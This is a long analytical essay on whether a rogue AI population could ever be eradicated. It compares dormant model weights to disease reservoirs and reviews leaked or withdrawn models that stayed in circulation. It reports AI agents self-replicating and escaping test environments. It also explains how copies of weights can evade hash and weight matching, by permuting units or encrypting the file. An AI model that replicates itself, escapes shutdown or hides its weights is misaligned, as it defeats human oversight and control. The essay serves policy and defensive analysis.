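# Dormant copies and new model releases: can a rogue AI be eradicated?

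## What it would mean to eradicate a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against the wishes of those responsible for it. If such a system keeps itself running on several computers and copies itself without human permission, the running copies together form a rogue AI population. Most research on the danger is about prevention. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) found very little research on what people should do once a system has begun to operate outside human control.

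Switching off every computer running a rogue AI would stop it, but perhaps not permanently. An AI model is a file or a set of files, and copies may remain on disks and in backups. Developers also keep releasing new models that anyone can download, and one of these could become the basis of a similar rogue AI. Whether anyone could ever declare a rogue AI eradicated, as health authorities did with smallpox, depends on what happens to these copies and new models.

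### What a model consists of and what it takes to run one

Present-day AI systems are neural networks, in which many simple processing units pass numbers to one another in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a *weight*. The weights determine how the model turns input into output, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, because they are ordinary data.

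The file for a model with 27 billion parameters (weights) takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It fits on a cheap memory stick, and a home connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer it in a little over an hour. Storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, shrinks the file to 13.5 gigabytes but somewhat reduces the model's quality. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one external hard drive.

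To run the model, a program first loads the weights from storage into a computer's working memory, usually that of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The program converts the user's text into numbers, passes them through the layers, multiplying by the weights, and obtains a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the model uses every weight at each step, each fragment takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or about 54 billion for the 27-billion-parameter model. The 54 gigabytes of weights also have to fit into fast memory, with some room for intermediate results. One 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU or a few of the larger gaming cards are enough. To act as an agent, the model also needs a scaffold, meaning the program, instructions, memory files and tools around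 it.

A *running copy* is a set of weights that a computer has loaded and is using to produce output. A *dormant copy* is a set of weights in storage that nothing is executing. It has no clock and cannot respond to events, so some person or program has to load it. Loading it is a *restart*. Gruetzemacher considers whether a capable system might arrange its own restart before people shut it down. In that case, something besides the weights has stayed active, and investigators can at least look for it.

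A running copy is fairly easy to notice because it uses electricity, occupies hardware that somebody owns or pays for, and sends and receives traffic if it does anything online. A dormant copy shows none of these signs, and once encrypted, it looks like any other large encrypted file. Methods for finding running copies are therefore little help in finding dormant ones.

The number of dormant copies depends mainly on whether the developer released the model's weights. A company that keeps them private stores them on its own servers and in its own backups, so in principle it can count the copies. Nobody can count the copies of an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone may download and run. Developers post such models on hubs, websites such as Hugging Face that host weights for download, and each download leaves a copy on a disk that the hub does not control. The owners of those disks back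 them up, often automatically, so a file deleted today may still be in last month's backup. Some users also share models by torrent, in which the participants' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, with no central server for an authority to switch off.

Bengio and colleagues write, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." Hubs can take a model down, which they think puts a significant barrier in front of many casual users, but anyone determined can still get a copy that someone else has rehosted or kept.

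### Eradication, elimination and suppression

Epidemiologists have had to be careful about what counts as getting rid of a disease. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* sets out a hierarchy of goals that specialists discussed at the Dahlem Workshop in March 1997.

| Goal | Result | Do measures have to continue? | Dowdle's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression (Dowdle's "control") | The threat stays at a locally acceptable level | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
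| Elimination | No new infections in a defined region | Yes | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No new infections anywhere, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists, in nature or in the laboratory | No | None |

("Control" means something else in writing about AI, namely people's power over a system, so *suppression* is the safer word.)

Smallpox counts as eradicated although laboratories still hold the virus. By the same standard, a rogue AI would count as eradicated if no copies were running and the number would stay at zero without further effort, even if dormant copies remained. Deleting every copy would be extinction, which looks out of reach for a popular open-weight model. The comparison makes the AI case look safer than it is, because the remaining smallpox virus is guarded in a very small number of places, while a dormant model could be on the laptop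 of someone who doesn't guard it and may not remember having it.

The distinction matters in practice because it determines whether the effort can stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that holding a rogue AI down costs the world $100 million a year, indefinitely. Discounted at 5% a year, those payments are worth $2 billion today; at 1%, they are worth $10 billion. A one-off campaign that cost less than that and succeeded would save money overall. Dowdle reported that the workshop found it unclear whether and how to discount effects so far ahead, and warned that eradication programmes bring higher short-term costs and a greater risk of failure. If a campaign removes 99% of a threat and then disbands, the threat may return within a few years.

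With AI, the continuing measures could be far worse than an annual bill. Gruetzemacher lists increasingly drastic ways to contain a rogue system, from isolating it in a single facility to cutting networks, shutting down data centres and, as a last resort, cutting electrical power. A contained system may only be dormant, in which case lifting the measures would put the authorities roughly back where they started. Gruetzemacher names one sure method, which is to keep some or all of the measures in place indefinitely, but calls it extremely costly. It is hard to imagine a country keeping its internet cut off for decades because a copy might remain on a disk somewhere.

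Cheap measures, by contrast, can continue indefinitely with little complaint. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, puts the damage from computer viruses, phishing and other cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year but still describes it as largely manageable. Cybercrime is suppressed rather than eradicated, and most people live with that. The case for eradicating a rogue AI therefore rests partly on how expensive and intrusive suppressing it would be.

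### Reservoirs

If a threat returns to a place after people removed it, it must have either persisted somewhere else or arisen anew. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (Haydon et al., 2002) defines a *reservoir* as one or more connected populations or environments in which a pathogen can persist permanently and from which it passes to a "target population", the population one wants to protect.

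On this definition, something is a reservoir only in relation to a target. Spotted hyenas in the Serengeti carry their own strain of rabies, but Haydon and colleagues declined to call them a reservoir because no one had found that strain causing disease in any other species. Ashford (2003), in *When Is a Reservoir Not a Reservoir?*, preferred to define a reservoir without a target, as any ecological system in which the infectious agent survives indefinitely. For AI, the definition with a target seems more useful. If the target is the world's internet-connected computers, weights on a model hub are part of a reservoir, but the same weights on a disk in a safe that nobody will ever open are not, because they survive without threatening those computers.

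An eradication campaign can fail if its planners misidentify which populations sustain the threat. Haydon and colleagues give the example of Zimbabwe, where people caught rabies from both dogs and jackals, and jackals accounted for more than a quarter of confirmed animal cases. Vaccinating dogs would end human rabies there if jackals could not sustain the disease without reinfection from dogs. Otherwise, jackals would reintroduce it. Case counts could not show which was true, because a population can have a large outbreak of an infection that it cannot sustain. A model hub may resemble a population of this kind. Most users get a model from the hub, but the model's existence does not depend on it, because anyone who downloaded the model could upload it again.

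There are three broad tactics against a threat with a reservoir, and each has a counterpart for AI:

- Act within the target population, as doctors do when they vaccinate people against yellow fever. For a rogue AI, this means shutting down running copies.
- Block the path from reservoir to target, as game fences keep foot-and-mouth disease away from cattle. The counterpart is preventing restarts, e.g. by denying computing power to whoever would carry them out.
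- Act on the reservoir itself, by culling, treating or vaccinating the animals in it. Here that means finding and deleting dormant copies.

Haydon and colleagues point out that each tactic requires more knowledge of the reservoir than the one before. Shutting down a running copy doesn't require knowing where the dormant copies are, but a programme of deletion depends almost entirely on that knowledge.

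In one respect, a rogue AI's weights are harder to eradicate than a pathogen. A pathogen has to keep infecting new hosts, and in a closed population below a certain size (the *critical community size*) it eventually dies out by chance. Weights have no such minimum, because even if disks fail and owners delete old files, one intact copy is enough to make any number of new ones.

### How far AI systems have come

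Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This is a stricter condition than being rogue. A system that escapes its developer's control for an afternoon is rogue during that time, but few would call that a loss of control in this sense.

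To get that far, a system would have to persist despite attempts to shut it down. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that researchers had demonstrated persistence only in certain laboratory settings. In one study, experimenters presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. Models could not yet reliably complete other steps needed for replication, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computing power.

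Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reported on experiments in May 2026 in which the safety group Palisade Research had models copy themselves onto other machines without human help. Over the summer, AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. But Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quoted METR, which tests AI agents, as believing that the agents of February and March 2026 could not have sustained a sizeable rogue deployment against a company's high-priority effort to shut it down. METR added that this could change rapidly. In October Anthropic warned that autonomous self-replication was close, according to Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026). Sourbut, writing the same month, still classed full escape as hypothetical, and by early December 2026 nobody had publicly reported a self-sustaining rogue AI population.

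### Two ways back, and three questions

Suppose such a population did arise and people stopped every running copy. It could return if a dormant copy were restarted. The new running copies would belong to the same *lineage*, meaning all copies and modified versions descended from one rogue AI. A similar rogue AI could also arise from a newly released model without descending from any earlier rogue AI, which is called *independent re-emergence*.

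Deleting old weights helps prevent restarts but not re-emergence. Dowdle's definition of eradication concerns infection by "a specific agent", so if a second, unrelated rogue AI appeared a month after the last copy of the first had stopped, the first would still count as eradicated. But the measures against rogue AI would have to continue, and ending them was the reason for aiming at eradication. Before a monitoring programme can be stood down, both restarts and re-emergence have to be impossible, or at least so rare that the programme is not worth its cost.

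There is no rogue AI population to study, so evidence about how such problems end has to come largely from other fields. *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) suggests a comparison with invasive species. Diseases, weeds and malware offer other comparisons with longer records. For each, we can ask how much of the threat remained after removal efforts, how often something reactivated the remainder, and whether it then spread.

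The danger from dormant copies depends on both how often they are restarted and how far each restart spreads. Suppose that 10,000 dormant copies of a rogue AI remain and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being restarted in any given year, which makes one restart a year on average. The spread depends on the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of new copies that one copy produces before somebody removes it. If R is 0.5, a restart leads on average to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 running copies in all before the outbreak ends, so the 10,000 files are only a nuisance. If R is 2, some restarts will still die out by chance, but the average number of copies doubles with each generation and passes 1,000 by the tenth. Deleting 9,900 of the files would then reduce restarts to one in a hundred years on average, but a single restart could still start a growing outbreak.

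## Leaked and withdrawn models that stayed in circulation

Companies have tried several times to take back ordinary AI models that other people had already copied. Nobody has yet had to find every copy of a rogue AI's weights, but the results of these attempts give some idea of how many copies a removal effort misses.

### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered researchers LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. LLaMA outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account of the leak from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta approved applicants case by case and required them to agree to a non-commercial licence. A week later somebody posted a torrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

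At two bytes per parameter, the four models take up about 236 gigabytes, a long but manageable download on a home connection. People downloading a torrent also upload the pieces they already have, so rising demand adds sources instead of overloading one. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop soon found LLaMA available through several torrents. Someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

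Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests. In a copyright notice dated 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) complained to GitHub about a repository (a project folder) called llama-dl. Other users had made their own copies of it, known as forks. Meta alleged that all or most of the forks infringed its rights to the same extent as the original, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. Because llama-dl contained a script for downloading the weights rather than the weights themselves, the takedown blocked 403 ways of getting the files but didn't delete anyone's copy.

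The torrents were harder to stop because no central server held the files. A lawyer can send notices only to the websites that list a torrent or to the sharers' internet providers. That July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for public download, which removed much of the reason to pursue the old files. In 2025 Hugging Face still hosted the original weights in a converted format, on a page that asked visitors to use them only if Meta had granted them access.

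Meta has also objected to modified versions of its later models. In 2026, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta Inc*, it served a legal notice on the Heretic project, whose software strips refusals out of open-weight models. The project removed its Llama derivatives from every repository it controlled, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

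### WizardLM 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Meta wrote to GitHub after LLaMA had been circulating for more than two weeks, but Microsoft withdrew a model within hours and still failed to stop copies from spreading. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed the "toxicity testing" that the company required before a release. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model before the deletion and then uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

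The start-up Runway posted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text, on Hugging Face in October 2022, and hobbyists built many modified versions. Runway deleted the page in late August 2024 with little explanation. Eight months earlier, Stanford researchers had reported finding child abuse images in LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train the model. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working until their users pointed them to another copy. Volunteers soon posted a copy of the withdrawn files on Hugging Face itself.

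Meta could argue that the people sharing LLaMA had no permission to do so. But Microsoft and Runway had released their models under licences that allow redistribution, so they would have little basis for a copyright notice. The same could be true of a rogue AI built on an open-weight model, and the authorities would then need some other legal power to order its removal.

### Civitai's deepfake adapters

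A much larger removal took place in 2025 on Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models. These include many adapters, small files of extra weights that can make a base model depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified more than 34,000 downloadable model variants intended to generate images of identifiable people. Civitai hosted the overwhelming majority, and users had downloaded them more than 15 million times since the site's launch in November 2022.

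In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that the site then deleted at least 50,000 of them. Civitai had promised the original uploaders "a short period of time" before the removal. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and the announcement spurred them on. Some shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. By July more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

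The archivists gave their uploads generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name turned up nothing. They also ran a separate website where visitors could find links to the mirrors by entering a model's old name, its old Civitai address or its hash (a code computed from the file's contents). 404 Media's reporter found the models by entering details there from Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models.

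On these figures, about one model in ten had reappeared. The other nine may also have survived, since the count covers a single host and leaves out every copy on a private disk. But the ban made the models harder to get. Someone who could once have found a model by searching Civitai now had to know that the archive existed, and the model might not be there. If a rogue AI's weights became harder to find in the same way, fewer people would be able to restart it, so even an incomplete takedown would have some value.

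Hugging Face's response was slow and partial. For a follow-up later in July 2025, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer's reporters sent the company the addresses of the models they had reviewed. Hugging Face removed some but not all of them, and didn't ban the most prolific uploaders, although a few accounts appeared to be responsible for much of the material. A year later the non-profit AI Forensics found that the site still hosted tools for making sexual deepfakes, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The files were on public pages on Hugging Face's own servers, and its policy forbids sexual content made without consent, so the main obstacle to removing them seems to have been the company's willingness to look for them.

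### What a takedown can reach

A host can delete a file from its servers, remove the page from its search listings and close the uploader's account. It can find further copies by comparing hashes. Civitai identifies its models by their SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit number computed from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and the chance that two different files share one by accident is negligible. Hugging Face records the same kind of hash for large files, so it could check its whole site against a list such as Wagner and Cetinic's, whatever the files were named.

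This only works for exact copies. Changing one bit of a file produces a completely different hash, and many ordinary operations change far more than that:

- storing each weight in fewer bits to save space
- converting the file to another format
- training the model a little further
- splitting the file into parts, or compressing it

None of these is necessarily an attempt to hide anything. Someone who wanted to evade a match could alter one weight slightly, and the model would behave as before.

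Investigators could compare the weights themselves instead, because a slightly altered model still has nearly the same numbers in the same places. This is harder to evade, but someone could still do it by reordering the units within a layer of the network and moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. Every unit in the next layer still receives the same total, so the model's output doesn't change apart from rounding errors. The number of possible orders for a layer of 10,000 units has more than 35,000 digits. A matching program can often undo the shuffle by pairing up units with similar weights, but this takes more computation than a hash. Neither hashing nor comparing weights works if the owner has encrypted the file.

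A host can examine only the files on its own service. Strangers have to be able to find a public mirror, so investigators can find it too, as 404 Media's reporter did. A copy on a disk in somebody's drawer leaves no public trail to follow.

### A law against possessing certain models

The police can examine a private disk, but they generally need to suspect an offence first, and hardly any country makes it an offence to possess a particular AI model. One exception is section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which creates an offence in England and Wales of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. "Thing" includes programs, services and information in electronic form, so it would cover a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The government's overview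 of the Act also describes an offence of making, adapting or supplying "nudification" tools, but this offence doesn't cover possession.

A possession offence covers dormant copies as well as running ones, because the prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone used the model. People have a defence if they did not know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it, or if they received it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A company that unknowingly stores such a file for a user commits no offence, provided it removes the file promptly on finding out. This gives hosts a strong reason to act on reports, but not to search their storage for copies.

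According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the law targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not the developers of general models. The ordinary image generators that offenders start from remain legal. A similar law against a rogue AI might ban its modified weights but leave the original open-weight model on people's disks.

The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72, which contains the offence, as "prospective", meaning not in force. In November Powell's *MOJ circular* listed further offences under the Act that had since taken effect, but not the one in section 72. That offence was probably still not in force in early December,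 and there appears to have been no prosecution under it. So there is no enforcement record from which to judge what share of such models the police could find.

Searches for illegal images give a rough idea of how police could look for copies of a model. British police keep a database of millions of known abuse files, and officers at the border can scan a phone or laptop for them in about 15 seconds. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% yielded useful intelligence. In principle, the police could add hashes of known models to such a database. However, the scan recognises only files that are already in the database, and the owner has to unlock the device. Under the new Act, officers can demand this only if they reasonably suspect that the device holds abuse material. Border scans would also miss most disks, because most never cross a border with a suspect.

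### Downloads, derivatives and copies

The available figures come mostly from Hugging Face, and they don't count how many copies of a popular model a search would have to find. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) gathered the site's records for about 2 million models, including download counts. Many of these models are derivatives, which people then modify further. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original.

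Any count of derivatives is likely too low. Hugging Face relies largely on uploaders to state which model theirs came from, and they often omit details. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important piece of descriptive information missing or wrong. An adapter uploaded as "Test model" with no stated parent would not be listed among its parent's derivatives.

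Download counts can overstate or understate how many copies of a model exist. For most models, Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a particular small file, usually the configuration file. A program that already has the weights may request this file again to check for updates, which adds to the count without creating a copy. Similarly, if a company's automated tests download the model to a fresh rented machine 200 times a day and wipe the machine each time, they add 73,000 downloads a year and leave no copies. But if somebody downloads a model once, makes three backups and shares it by torrent with 50 people, Hugging Face counts one download while 54 copies exist.

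Download counts alone aren't enough to estimate the number of dormant copies, because no one has measured what share of downloaded files still exists. The 34,000 deepfake models were downloaded 15 million times, an average of about 440 each. If only 1% of those downloads left a file that still exists, there would be 150,000 copies, or between four and five per model. If the share is 0.01%, most of the models have probably vanished, apart from copies that people made by other routes.

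### How copies disappear unaided

Copies also disappear when nobody is trying to eradicate the model. Owners delete old models to make room for better ones, disks fail, and cloud companies erase the files of customers who stop paying. Some copies last because their owners have forgotten them. Hugging Face's software keeps downloaded weights in a cache folder that many users never open, and the weights may stay there until the owner runs out of space or replaces the computer.

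A torrent can stop working while copies of its contents survive. A download can be completed only if the people sharing the file have every piece of it between them. Once the last person with a particular piece goes offline, newcomers cannot complete the download, and the file seems to be gone. But former sharers may still have it on disk, and any of them could start sharing it again years later.

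Suppose, as an illustration, that 10,000 copies of a model exist, half of those remaining disappear each year, and nobody makes new ones. About ten would be left after ten years, and the chance that any remained after twenty years would be only about 1%. If a tenth disappeared each year instead, nearly 3,500 would be left after ten years, and the expected number would take about 87 years to fall to one. If the owners made new copies as fast as they lost old ones, the number would not fall.

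Assuming a constant rate of loss is probably too optimistic. Casual users delete their copies early, which leaves a growing share of the remaining copies with archivists and others who back up their files and move them to new disks. The Civitai archivists went to some trouble to save files that they could no longer get from the original site. But the known cases are a biased sample, because a withdrawn model that nobody uploaded again would not make the news, and there may have been many of those.

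## Smallpox, yellow fever and Guinea worm: when a disease can be eradicated

A withdrawn AI model that vanishes leaves no record, but health authorities have been trying to eradicate diseases for more than a century and have documented their failures and successes. They have eradicated one human disease, smallpox. A campaign against yellow fever seemed close to success until researchers traced the virus to forest monkeys. Guinea worm, a parasite, has caused fewer than 60 known human cases a year since 2015, but it now circulates mainly in dogs.

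### What makes a disease eradicable

Dowdle lists three main conditions:

- Health workers have an effective way to interrupt transmission.
- They have practical tests that can detect any level of infection that could lead to transmission.
- The agent needs humans to complete its life cycle, has no other vertebrate reservoir and does not multiply in the environment.

A campaign also needs political commitment throughout, and a war can undo it. A disease that can't be eradicated now can become eradicable with a new vaccine or test. Dowdle adds that even an independent reservoir is "not an absolute barrier" if there are effective tools against it.

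Experts have tended to be optimistic when applying such criteria. In conclusions published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 1993, the International Task Force for Disease Eradication considered more than 90 diseases and judged that six could probably be eradicated with the technology of the time: Guinea worm, polio, mumps, rubella, lymphatic filariasis and cysticercosis. Campaigns already under way aimed to eradicate Guinea worm by 1995 and polio by 2000, but all six diseases still exist.

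### The share of people who must be immune

A vaccination campaign can stop a disease without reaching everyone. Suppose each case infects R other people on average when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix at random, immunity prevents a share p of those infections, so each case infects R × (1 − p) people on average. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1, which happens when p is greater than 1 − 1/R.

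Estimates of R for smallpox mostly lie between 3.5 and 6. If R is 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. A vaccine that protects 95% of the people who receive it would have to reach about 84% of the population. Measles spreads much more easily, and with an R of 15 its threshold is 93%.

In practice people don't mix at random. Unvaccinated people often live near one another, and smallpox kept spreading in parts of India where officially reported vaccination coverage was above 80%.

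The formula fits computers less well. An infected person meets a limited number of people before recovering or dying, so each contact with an immune person uses up one of the virus's chances to spread. But a program that fails to break into one computer can easily try another. Patching half the world's vulnerable computers would slow the program down, but it might not halve R if the program had time to find the other half.

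### Smallpox

Smallpox met all of Dowdle's conditions. The virus had no animal host, and survivors did not remain carriers. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, so health workers could find cases by showing villagers a photograph. Patients were most infectious after the rash appeared. The vaccine was cheap, it withstood tropical heat once freeze-dried, and a single dose protected people for years.

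When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was still infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The campaign began with mass vaccination, but a better method emerged in eastern Nigeria in late 1966. The American doctor William Foege and colleagues had too little vaccine for everyone there, so they looked for cases and vaccinated the people around each one. This *ring vaccination* stopped transmission in the area within months, although fewer than half the population had received the vaccine. It worked because people could see who was infected, and because the vaccine often protected contacts even a few days after exposure.

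The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. Search teams looked for further cases for two years before the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The campaign had cost about $300 million since 1967. By common estimates, eradication saves more than $1 billion a year in vaccination, treatment and quarantine.

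### Yellow fever

Yellow fever looked like an easier target at first. In 1900 US Army doctors in Cuba confirmed that a mosquito, now called *Aedes aegypti*, spread the disease. The mosquito breeds in water jars and cisterns around houses. Sanitary teams cleared these out and rid Havana of yellow fever within about a year.

During the First World War the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, set out to eradicate yellow fever. Its doctors believed that the virus could persist only in large cities, where births and immigration kept supplying people who had never had it. If they cleared the mosquitoes from these "key centres", they expected the infection to die out on its own in the smaller towns. This is the idea of a critical community size. The strategy seemed to work, and by the mid-1920s there were only a few known cases in the Americas, mostly in north-eastern Brazil.

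Then in 1928 yellow fever returned to Rio de Janeiro after an absence of about twenty years. In 1932 the foundation's Fred Soper and his colleagues investigated an outbreak in a rural Brazilian valley with no *Aedes aegypti*. Over the next few years, researchers established that treetop mosquitoes spread the virus among forest monkeys, and that people caught it while working in the forest. The doctors had been right about how the disease behaved in cities, but it could also persist without them.

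Yellow fever cannot be eradicated because no one has a practical way to vaccinate the monkeys of the Amazon or kill the mosquitoes in its canopy. Health authorities turned to protecting people instead, and from the late 1930s they had a very effective vaccine.

Whether yellow fever spreads from person to person depends on where it arrives. Between 2016 and 2018 it infected more than 2,000 people in Brazil and killed over 700, but most had caught it in or near forest, and investigators found no sign that city mosquitoes were passing it between people. In Angola's capital, Luanda, where the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* was common and many people were unvaccinated, an outbreak that began in December 2015 spread through the city and into the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The two countries confirmed nearly 1,000 cases in total.

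### How to identify a reservoir

The Rockefeller doctors took the absence of human cases as evidence that the virus was gone. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* describes a better test, at least in principle, which is to cut the target population off from every outside source of infection. If a disease that kept reappearing then dies out, it must have a reservoir. Lyme disease, for example, would vanish from humans if ticks stopped bringing it from other animals, so humans do not sustain it.

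Investigators can seldom isolate a whole population, so they usually rely on weaker evidence:

- Patients may have had more contact with a suspected host than healthy people have.
- Animals may carry the pathogen, or antibodies to it. This proves that they have caught it, but not that they can sustain it or pass it on.
- The pathogen's genes may match in the suspected host and the target.
- Treating or vaccinating the suspected host may reduce disease in the target.

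Acting on the second kind of evidence alone can be a serious mistake. In the 1950s researchers isolated the parasite that causes Rhodesian sleeping sickness from a single bushbuck, a kind of antelope. Officials assumed wildlife was the main source of human infection, and widespread culling followed. Researchers did not identify cattle as reservoir hosts until 1966, and current programmes treat cattle with drugs instead.

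People who identify a reservoir can fence it off instead of destroying it, as they do with game fences against foot-and-mouth disease. But the builders need to know which animals infect the cattle. Impala can be an important source of infection even where buffalo sustain the virus, so a fence that stops only buffalo may fail.

Destroying a reservoir can also remove a source of information. Howler monkeys often die of yellow fever, and Brazilian health authorities treat dead monkeys as a warning to vaccinate people nearby. The disadvantage of blocking transmission to people is that it must continue indefinitely. If a country stops vaccinating against yellow fever, its monkeys can still carry the virus, and each year more of its people have no immunity.

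### Guinea worm

A person catches Guinea worm by drinking water that contains infected water fleas, or by eating raw or undercooked fish or frogs that carry the larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long breaks through the skin, often on the leg. Cooling the wound in a pond eases the pain, but the worm then releases thousands of larvae into the water, where water fleas eat them.

There is still no vaccine or drug against Guinea worm. The campaign has relied on cloth filters, clean wells, a chemical that kills water fleas, and volunteers who keep patients out of the water. These measures reduced human cases from an estimated 3.5 million a year in 1986 to 15 in 2024, according to WHO's *Summary of the Fortieth Meeting of the International Task Force* (2026). Doctors had long known that animals could carry the worm, but until health workers in Chad found infected dogs in 2012, they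 thought such infections were misdiagnosed, were not passed on, or were too rare to sustain the worm.

Genetic analysis has since shown that worms from people and animals belong to the same populations. Researchers have even matched parent worms in one kind of host with offspring in the other. The campaign therefore has to reach zero in animals as well, and that is proving harder. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #330* (2026), a newsletter from the American charity that leads the campaign, gives these totals:

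| Country | Human cases, 2024 | Human cases, 2025 | Infected animals, 2024 | Infected animals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 0 | 0 | 310 | 445 |
| Chad | 9 | 4 | 281 | 146 |
| Angola | 0 | 0 | 39 | 70 |
| Mali | 0 | 0 | 28 | 17 |
| Ethiopia and South Sudan | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **World** | **15** | **10** | **664** | **684** |

The only confirmed human case of Guinea worm in the first five months of 2026 was in Ethiopia, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026). But allAfrica's *Angola* (2026) reported two human cases in the province of Cunene between January and August, which makes at least three worldwide. Cunene also had 94 infected dogs and cats over the same months, more than in all of 2025. In November, Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reported that animal infections were rising again in one province of Chad.

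Cameroon eliminated Guinea worm in 1997, and WHO certified it free of the worm in 2007. Infections then crossed the border from Chad, and health workers rediscovered the worm in 2019. By 2025 Cameroon had nearly two-thirds of the world's known infections, all in 19 villages of a single district. WHO declared the country endemic again in April 2026. More intensive work there seems to be reducing infections, with 88 infected animals in January to April 2026, down from 250 in the same months of 2025.

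In Angola, nearly all the Guinea worms belong to a single maternal line, whereas other affected countries have many lines. WHO takes this as a sign that Angola's worm population started small, although the data can't show whether the worm had newly arrived or had been there all along, missed by surveillance. Either way, a few worms were enough to start an epidemic among dogs.

Finding the last infections takes a lot of work. National programmes offer cash rewards for reports and investigated more than a million of them in 2025, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026). That is over 1,400 reports for each confirmed infection in a person or animal. Even so, the worms' genetic diversity suggests that every affected country is missing some infections, and no test in general use can detect a worm before it emerges. In Mali, armed conflict kept health workers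 out of about a quarter of the affected places in 2025, and the programme there is asking for a ceasefire.

Dogs are easier to manage than monkeys in a rainforest. Owners can tie up their dogs during the season when they would catch or spread the worm, and can bury fish guts so that dogs don't eat them. Chad has used such measures to cut its animal infections six years in a row. One model that WHO describes has Chad eliminating the worm before 2030 if people apply the known measures well enough, while another has a "long tail" lasting until about 2050. No one yet knows whether wild carnivores such as genets could sustain the worm without dogs and people. If they can, the campaign may face the same problem as with yellow fever, which persists in wild monkeys.

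### The smallpox virus that remains

Laboratories still held the smallpox virus after the disease stopped spreading. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, but investigators never settled how it had reached her. Her mother also caught the disease but survived. Nobody else fell ill after health workers isolated and vaccinated hundreds of contacts. In 1973, a laboratory assistant in London had caught the virus at work, and two hospital visitors who caught it from her died.

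WHO pressed laboratories to destroy their smallpox samples or hand them over. About 75 laboratories reported holding the virus in the mid-1970s. By 1984 there were two official repositories, one at the CDC in Atlanta and the other in Moscow. The Moscow stock later moved to the Vector institute in Siberia.

But that count was incomplete. In July 2014 a scientist clearing out a cold-storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. The CDC found that virus from two of them could still grow, and destroyed the vials the following year. The laboratory's staff had forgotten the vials, so no inventory based on asking laboratories what they held could have found them. Other omissions may have been deliberate. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had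 produced smallpox virus by the ton.

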